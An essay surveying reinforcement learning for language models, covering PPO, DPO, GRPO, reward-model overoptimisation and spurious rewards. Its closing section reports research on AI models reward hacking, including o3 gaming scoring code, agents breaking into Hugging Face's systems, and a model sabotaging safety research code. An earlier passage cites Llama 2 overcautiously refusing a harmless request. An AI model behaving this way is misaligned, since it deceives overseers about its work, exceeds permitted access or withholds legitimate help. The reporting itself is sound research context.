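where ρ is the original language model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was under the original model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from where it started.

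The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original language model, whereas PPO's clipping compares the policy only with a very recent version of itself. With clipping alone, fifty small updates that each multiply a token's probability by 1.1 could take it from 0.5% to 59%. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the policy within the range of answers for which the reward model was valid.

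They first tested the method on a known reward, a program that rated how positive a text was. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons gave nearly the same result as training directly on the program's ratings. They then asked people to pick the most positive or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. For positive text, people also preferred it 77% of the time to text from a model trained on the program's ratings.

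This is good evidence that PPO can learn from human judgements, which were far noisier than a game score. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

After training on 60,000 judgements, the model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that beat human-written ones 96% of the time. But 71% of the sentences in them were copied from the post, and for news articles the figure was 98%. The judges slightly preferred a copy of the first three sentences to the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some judges looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. PPO had maximised a reward that differed from what the researchers wanted.

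OpenAI extended the approach to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on human demonstrations, then applied RLHF with PPO. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The demonstrations also helped, so this comparison shows the value of the whole procedure rather than PPO alone.

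### Was PPO the right algorithm?

An algorithm can work on a new kind of reward without being the best choice for it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared PPO with much simpler methods, including REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992. Their version of REINFORCE treats a whole answer as a single action and changes the weights in the direction

average of (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

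R is the reward for the answer, including the KL penalty, and b is the average reward so far in training. The method has no clipping and no critic.

A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last is 6 − (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 4 points above the average of the others, so training makes it more likely. The first is 2.67 points below the average of the others, so training makes it less likely. The third equals the average of the others and has no effect.

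Ahmadian and colleagues trained two language models, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful and harmless conversations, using a dataset from Anthropic known as HH. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's text was better than a reference text from the dataset:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
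|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO without clipping, using only observed rewards | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The simplest methods performed best in every column. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to differences between language models and the benchmarks PPO was designed for.

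A pretrained model starts with a strong policy. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but only a few are likely to follow a given text, so a noisy update seldom does serious damage. PPO's clipping, which limits how far each update moves the policy, affected less than 5% of the data in an average batch, and removing it slightly improved the results, although removing it on HalfCheetah had been disastrous.

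The reward also comes only once, at the end of the answer. On a robot task, the critic helps identify which of a thousand actions led to the reward, but its predictions add errors of their own. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on those predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues got the best results at λ = 1, where PPO uses the rewards that actually followed and needs the critic only as a baseline. Results got steadily worse as they lowered λ.

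Finally, the transitions are known, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. The problem therefore reduces to choosing one answer to one prompt. Dropping the critic also leaves one fewer large model to keep in memory.

These explanations are convincing, but the margin by which PPO lost is less so. On HH with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt. Answers of about a dozen words suggest that something went wrong with this PPO run, perhaps because of its settings. The study also relied on GPT-4's judgements without checking them against people's.

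### Dropping the reinforcement learning

Other researchers went further and removed the reinforcement learning step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that the best policy under a reward r with a KL penalty has a simple form:

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

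The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Any policy therefore implies a prediction about which answer people prefer. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, their implied rewards differ by log 4. The usual preference formula then gives A an 80% chance of being preferred.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to make these implied predictions match people's actual choices. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write any answers during training. The DPO paper reported results as good as PPO's or better, with almost no tuning.

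Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They begin with an example in which the original model can give three answers, but gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The only data is that people prefer A to B. DPO's training objective is fully satisfied once the probability of B is zero, even if the model now gives A 10% of the time and C 90%. PPO can't end up there, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer the original model never gives. Real language models give every answer some small probability, so the problem is less extreme in practice, but the example shows how DPO can drift towards answers nobody has judged.

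Xu's team saw signs of this on a safety dataset, where the original model's answers were quite different from the ones people had compared. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. DPO's figure rose to 71.8% when they first trained the model on safe answers from the dataset. It reached 99.9% when they repeatedly generated new answers and had a reward model compare them, but DPO's answers were then much less helpful than PPO's.

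Xu and colleagues also found that PPO needed careful engineering. In one of their tests, a model with 34 billion parameters wrote programs to solve introductory coding problems, and unit tests supplied the reward:

| Training | Problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| Plus rescaled advantages | 38.1% |
| Plus large batches | 42.3% |
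| Plus a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

Basic PPO made the model much worse. Rescaling advantages and using large batches were already common practice in reinforcement learning, so both the field's algorithm and some of its practical knowledge were useful here. On harder programming contests, the fully tuned version solved 22.4% of the problems and DPO solved none. But unit tests are a checkable reward, so these results provide little evidence about training on human preferences.

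The conversation dataset HH gives a more relevant comparison, because both Xu's and Ahmadian's teams used it. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, Xu's team found that GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. In Ahmadian's experiments with the original Llama, DPO beat the reference answers 61.9% of the time and PPO 32.0%. The ranking reversed even though the judge was the same and the models were similar in size.

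Xu's additions to PPO don't explain this. On HH, even the basic version scored 0.706 on a reward model that the team used only for evaluation, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for the fully tuned PPO. The cause may be the different base models or details of the two implementations. Henderson's team had found equally large differences between implementations of one algorithm on HalfCheetah. Two careful studies of the same human judgements disagree about which method is better, so a ranking on Atari is unlikely to settle the question.

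### A reward that is valid only near its data

McKinney's two-room experiment showed that a learned reward can become less accurate as the agent improves, once the agent moves beyond the reward model's training data. Working on ordinary benchmarks did not prepare researchers for this problem. A game's score may reward the wrong behaviour, as in CoastRunners, but it doesn't lose accuracy as the agent improves. An Atari game, for example, calculates its score correctly however strangely the agent plays.

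Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required a very large number of judgements, so they replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a language model on a small reward model's scores, and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

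The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 900 | 4.5 |
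| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 3,025 | −0.1 |

The peak is where log d = a/b − 1, which is near d = 20 in this example. By d = 55 all of the improvement is gone, although the learned reward is at its highest so far. These values of a and b are illustrative, and the formula fails very close to d = 0.

Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error in the reward model matter. Random errors give some mediocre answers high scores, so optimisation partly selects for those errors instead of better answers. This slows the improvement but would not reverse it. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping.

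A better reward model makes a large difference. Larger reward models had a lower b and almost the same a. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and raises the highest gold score from 5.0 to 10.9. A larger policy started out better but gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The KL penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift away from the starting policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they couldn't explain.

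Collecting new judgements during training should help, since the reward model is then trained on the policy's current answers. Under simplifying assumptions, replacing the reward model at k equal stages adds b·d·log k to the gold score. At d = 20 in the example, four stages would raise the score from 5.0 to 11.9. Ziegler's team had tried something similar by retraining the reward model 19 times while PPO ran. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a single reward model about two-thirds of the time, but retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

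Changing the algorithm does not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The gold score again rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula from PPO's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still extrapolate from a limited set of comparisons.

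Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a theoretical reason why a better optimiser can't solve this. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, and a method may use M comparisons and move a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy. They prove that the average improvement of any method, however clever, is at most

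σ √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread in quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. More data does, but slowly. Leaving p aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula's shape on language models, because real answers are not independent draws from a bell curve. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. The predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n and a related method of reweighting answers. They did not test PPO, although the mathematical limit would apply to it too.

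All these experiments used a model in place of people, so they leave out a further gap between people's judgements and what they actually want. The copied summaries show that this gap can be large.

### When a rising reward is not progress

On a benchmark, the reward that trains the agent is usually also the score that researchers report, so a higher reward means a better agent by definition. Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that people who train language models still assume a higher reward means a better model, although this is no longer justified. In RLHF, the reward model's accuracy, the policy's reward and the finished model's test results are separate measures, and improving one need not improve the others.

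A reward model may be right about most pairs of answers but wrong about the answers that PPO finds. Some researchers call this objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and then plans with its predictions. A model that predicts well on average may be poor at the few predictions that matter for the task. Reward models typically agree with people on only 60% to 75% of new comparisons, and it is unclear how much of the rest is error and how much is disagreement among people.

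Lambert and Calandra mention, for example, a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. They think the reward model scored cautious phrases too highly and that optimising for those scores led to the refusal. This is plausible, but their position paper reports no experiment tracing the refusal to the reward model. Refusals could also come from the demonstrations or from what the judges were told to prefer.

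They advise studying one part of the system while keeping the others fixed. For example, a test of a new reward model should use the same optimiser and final tests as the old one. They also doubt that the best reward model is the one from which a policy most easily earns a high score, and would choose the one whose scores agree most closely with the final tests.

### Which parts carried over

The policy gradient carried over most clearly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that PPO and GRPO dominate current training of language models after pretraining. GRPO is a variant of PPO that, like RLOO, replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. They give DPO as the main example of a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Their survey covers training on human preferences together with training on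 checkable rewards, so it doesn't show which algorithm is now most common in laboratories for training on preferences.

This success is weaker evidence for the value of benchmark research than it may seem, because REINFORCE predates both the Atari and simulated robot benchmarks. Those benchmarks contributed more to the engineering around the policy gradient, such as large batches and rescaled advantages, and Xu's experiments suggest that this engineering is valuable.

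Clipping, which limits each update, carried over only in part. It mattered far less for Ahmadian's language models than for HalfCheetah, but those models changed slowly and learned from fresh answers. Clipping may matter more when a lab reuses old answers many times to save compute. The KL penalty, which limits the total distance from the starting model, serves a purpose that doesn't arise in a benchmark with an exact reward.

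The ranking of methods did not carry over. PPO did better than a plain policy gradient method on most of the simulated robots, but Ahmadian's team found the reverse on language models. Researchers also did not choose PPO's successors based on the Atari results. ACER finished ahead of PPO in most games, but Yang and colleagues describe methods of its type, which combine a critic with the reuse of old data, as largely unexplored for language models. Methods like Q-learning are also largely unexplored there, though nobody has shown that they would do badly.

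Ahmadian's explanation for the change in ranking depends on a good starting policy, known transitions and a single reward at the end. All of these would be the same if a program had judged the answers, so the change should not be attributed to human preferences. The explanation may not apply when a language model uses tools over many steps, because the model then receives information from outside. Some researchers argue that a critic is useful again in these long tasks.

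Learning a reward does cause one difficulty, overoptimisation, which affects PPO, best-of-n sampling and DPO. In these experiments, it helped to use a larger reward model, collect more or newer comparisons, and stop optimising in time. A researcher who had worked only with benchmark rewards would have had no reason to study any of these remedies.

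## Do results on automatically checked answers carry over to work that only people can judge?

Researchers now use mathematics and programming problems to study reinforcement learning in language models, much as they once used Atari games to study game-playing agents. They choose problems with checkable rewards, so a program can score every attempt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that these rewards are appealing because they are precise and don't require a separately trained reward model. Like a game's score, a checkable reward also avoids the overoptimisation that affects learned rewards.

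Answers to most requests to a language model cannot be checked automatically. People ask for summaries, advice and stories, where many different answers can be good and only a reader can tell which ones are. Results on checked answers could carry over to this work in two ways. An algorithm developed on mathematics might also learn well from judgements of quality, or a model trained only on mathematics might get better at open-ended tasks.

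### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
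4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the algorithm updates the model with PPO's clipped objective, often with a KL penalty as well.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token in the two right answers more likely and every token in the two wrong ones less likely, even those in correct steps.

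If only one of the four attempts is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others each get −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four get the same score, the group provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all four attempts about 81% of the time, so very hard problems contribute little.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in reward scale, which caused trouble on Atari. Rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. But this is a drawback when the reward comes from a judge instead of a checker. Scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 also become +1, −1, −1 and +1, so a tiny, possibly accidental difference in quality counts as much as the difference between right and wrong.

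GRPO became a standard choice after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Yang and colleagues credit R1 with popularising training on checkable rewards. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without demonstrations, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. For the released model, DeepSeek also used reward models to score answers to general requests.

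### When random rewards work

Even on mathematics, a higher score after this training may say little about the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and several rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The first version of the paper's abstract, by Shao and colleagues, lists these gains:

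| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports that other model families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, often improved little or got worse with random rewards.

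Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 60% can gain 12 percentage points before it reaches the limit, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to do. Qwen was already likely to write code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and the share of its answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

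Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and recorded how often the model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often it gave the right answer to a question it had not fully seen:

| Model | Test | Reproduced the rest | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
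| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench's problems are newer than the model, so it could not have memorised them. The table is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

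They also found that Qwen's starting score was too low. The usual test wraps each question in a chat template, a fixed layout that the base model had never learned to use. The model did much better without the template, so part of the reported improvement came only from the model adjusting to the layout. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection in an essay that compares the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official ones.

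Contamination can't explain all the gains from random rewards, however. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also helped some Llama models and QwQ, another Alibaba model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and propose that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If a model gets nine answers right in a group of ten, random rewards can reinforce at most one wrong answer, whereas a weak model produces many wrong answers that could be rewarded. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that random rewards helped Llama, but on only two of the paper's tasks.

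### One lucky run

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They used two versions of OLMo 2 that its developers had saved during training. The earlier one came from the end of general training on web text, and the later one had also been trained on a small amount of specialised material.

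Each version wrote a set of answers, which then received random rewards. Both versions trained on both sets, with exactly the same answers and rewards for each. There were 16 runs of every combination:

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
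| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from each set of answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so Chen's explanation cannot account for this difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it did not fully use, and that random rewards reinforced them by chance in some runs.

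The 80% result comes from only one of 16 runs. That run gained 66.5 points, while all 16 gained about 72 in total, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point each. Wu's finding that random rewards make training unstable fits this pattern. Part of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from comparing typical runs with lucky ones.

In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The instruction evidently gave the model more useful information than the reward did.

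These results resemble those from offline datasets on which a constant reward trained good policies. In both cases, most of the useful information did not come from the reward. So an improvement in Qwen's performance on mathematics is weak evidence that a new algorithm or reward works, unless researchers also test random rewards, a different model family and problems written after the model was trained.

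### The same algorithm with a searched reward

The reward can also matter a great deal. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with instructions such as putting a watch in a safe. In the hardest test, the model trained on four types of task and then attempted two others.

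Their method, DERL, has a second, smaller language model that writes reward formulas. Each formula combines four numbers: whether the agent completed the task, and how well its actions matched their stated purpose in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula was

success + (first × middle)/2 − last/3

A successful attempt with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. DERL trains a policy on each formula and measures the policy's success rate on tasks set aside from the training data. That rate is the reward for the model that writes the formulas, which also learns by GRPO.

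| Reward for the agent | Familiar types of task | Unfamiliar types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 76.6% | 29.7% |
| Equal-weight average of the four numbers | 88.1% | 30.5% |
| Formula found by the search | 91.0% | 65.0% |

All three agents started from the same model and trained on the same data with GRPO, and their results are averaged over four runs. The agent with the searched reward had a shorter final training, at 100 epochs compared with 150 for the other two.

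However, the search trained up to 128 additional policies for 40 epochs each, for a total of up to 5,120 epochs, about 34 times the length of an ordinary run. The formula also used information about individual steps that a pass-or-fail reward lacks. That information was not enough by itself, because the equal-weight average used it too and scored only 30.5%.

To test whether the extra computing explains the improvement, Cheng and colleagues compared DERL with a random search that tried as many formulas on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.2% with DERL's best formula, 76.5% with the random search's best formula, and 75.8% with a pass-or-fail reward. So learning to write formulas helped there, but the differences were small and are weak evidence about the much larger gap on ALFWorld. That comparison would be fairer if the pass-or-fail agent had a similar budget for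 tuning its own settings.

Even so, someone who had tried only the pass-or-fail reward might have concluded that GRPO handles unfamiliar tasks poorly, when the reward was at least partly to blame. On the harder MATH problems, by contrast, the searched formula raised accuracy only from 59.1% to 60.5%, and the equal-weight average lowered it to 54.9%. A pass-or-fail reward was already adequate for mathematics, so nobody could have predicted from those results how poorly it would do on a long household task.

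### Replacing the checker with a checklist

In ALFWorld, a program can still check whether the watch is in the safe. For medical advice, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer to a particular question should do. The team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had language models write 7 to 20 items for each question, based on a reference answer. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the answers.

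One version of the reward adds up the weights of the items an answer satisfies and divides by the total weight. Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric with two essential items, one important item and one optional item therefore has a total weight of 3. An answer that misses only the important item gets 2.3/3 = 0.77, and one that misses only an essential item gets 2/3 = 0.67. A checkable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single item, "the answer is correct".

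The version that worked best did not use this formula. The judge saw the rubric and gave the whole answer a rating from 1 to 10. GRPO needed no change for either version, and the trained model was Qwen2.5-7B. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
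| Judge rates the answer without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The comparison without a reference answer shows that much of the benefit comes from expert knowledge in the reference answers, not only from the checklist format. Rubrics written by models did about as well as those written by people, as long as the models could see a reference answer.

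These results show that GRPO can learn from judgements as well as from checked answers, but the judgements came from GPT-4o-mini, not people. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main evaluations, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on rubrics. However, the rubric-trained models also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

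Gunjal and colleagues also measured whether rubrics make judge models agree more with people. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a worse copy of each, and asked judges of different sizes to rate both. Rubrics helped every judge, especially the small ones. But spotting a deliberately damaged answer is probably easier than choosing between two reasonable ones, so it is less certain that rubrics help when the differences are subtle.

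Other researchers have tried to make open-ended tasks more like checkable ones. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns them into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check which option the model picks. But a model may be able to pick the better of two stories without being able to write a good one. *Writing-Zero* (2025) keeps the writing task and has a model compare pairs of texts according to written principles. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites work in which using checkable rewards for some problems and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

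### Better answers outside mathematics, or better formatting?

A model trained on mathematics often scores higher on general knowledge tests too, which suggests that it has learned to reason better in general. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, checked whether the answers had improved. Most tests use a program called an answer extractor to find the model's choice in its text, and many extractors look first, or only, for an answer inside a box. Training on mathematics teaches models to put their answers in a box, so their scores could rise even if their answers were no better.

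For example, one question asked for the average speed of a runner. The original Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the version trained on mathematics put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marked the original model wrong.

Lyu compared four pairs of published models, each consisting of a base model with about 7 billion parameters and a version of it trained on mathematics. On three multiple-choice tests, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 percentage points higher when answers were extracted with code copied from public sources. The gain was only 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a single extractor that accepted an answer either in a box or in the text. About 82% of the original gain therefore came from formatting. The figure was 77% when other language models read the responses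 instead.

The result depends on the model. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from formatting, because the base model already used the box when asked. Lyu also wrote the prompts and used some extractors on tests that the extractors' makers had not used them for, so the 82% does not apply directly to published scores. The result still shows that a large apparent gain in general knowledge can come from a habit the model picked up in mathematics.

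### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training on mathematics makes a model better at open-ended conversation, which, unlike multiple-choice questions, has no known answers. They noticed that earlier comparisons changed both the training prompts and the reward at once, so they trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts each time, varying only the prompts and the reward.

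The checker for mathematics compared the final answer with the known one. For questions from mixed subjects, mostly scientific ones, a small model made that comparison. The reward model scored the whole response and never saw a reference answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests of open-ended requests in which a language model judges how often an answer beats one from a reference model:

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
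|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers improved conversation. It produced 45% of the gain from training on conversation on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement is probably because the training started from a base model with little practice at answering requests. Any training that rewards complete answers might help such a model, and the gain could be smaller for a model that is already a good assistant.

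Training on more automatically checked problems did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that other researchers trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

Carry-over in the other direction, from conversation to mathematics and programming, was much more complete. The model trained on conversation was trained without reference answers, yet it nearly matched the mathematics model on MATH-500 and programming. On the hardest competition problems, from AIME, it scored 11.7% compared with the mathematics model's 14.3%. Better formatting does not explain these gains. On MATH-500, only 1.8% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

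The table also separates the effects of the prompts and the reward. On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. On mixed-subject prompts it added 12.7, since these questions leave more room for one correct answer to be better than another. Keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics to conversation prompts added 26.9. A reward model is evidently of limited use for conversation if the language model is trained only on problems where little except the final answer matters.

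Yin and colleagues found one possible sign of harm. In two runs, half the prompts were mathematics and half were conversation. When a checker scored the mathematics and a reward model scored the conversation, the model got 46.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 54.0 when the reward model scored both. It did slightly better on MATH-500, with 81.0 instead of 78.6, and Arena-Hard scores were almost equal. The researchers had divided the reward model's scores by 20 so that they were on a similar scale to the checker's. A different divisor would change the balance between the two halves, so using a checker may not be what lowered the AlpacaEval score.

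Language models also judged the open-ended tests, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences, possibly including one for long answers, since the models trained with a reward model on more open-ended prompts wrote more. But the conversation model still led the mathematics model on Arena-Hard, by 77.0 to 62.8, after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. The experiment did not include a comparison by people.

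### Exact rewards can still be wrong

An automatic test is exact about what it measures, but a model can pass it without doing the intended work, as the CoastRunners agent scored points without finishing the race. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, described many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 model hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because models can see the scoring code there.

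Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no information about what people wanted, o3 used a hack even though it understood the intended behaviour. When METR asked it afterwards whether its approach matched the user's intentions, it answered no in ten out of ten trials.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

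Anthropic studied how reward hacking affects a model's other behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. At about the point when the model learned to hack these environments, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, for example, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

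After further training with ordinary RLHF on conversational prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in these environments worked better. It kept hacking, but the bad behaviour mostly stopped spreading to other situations.

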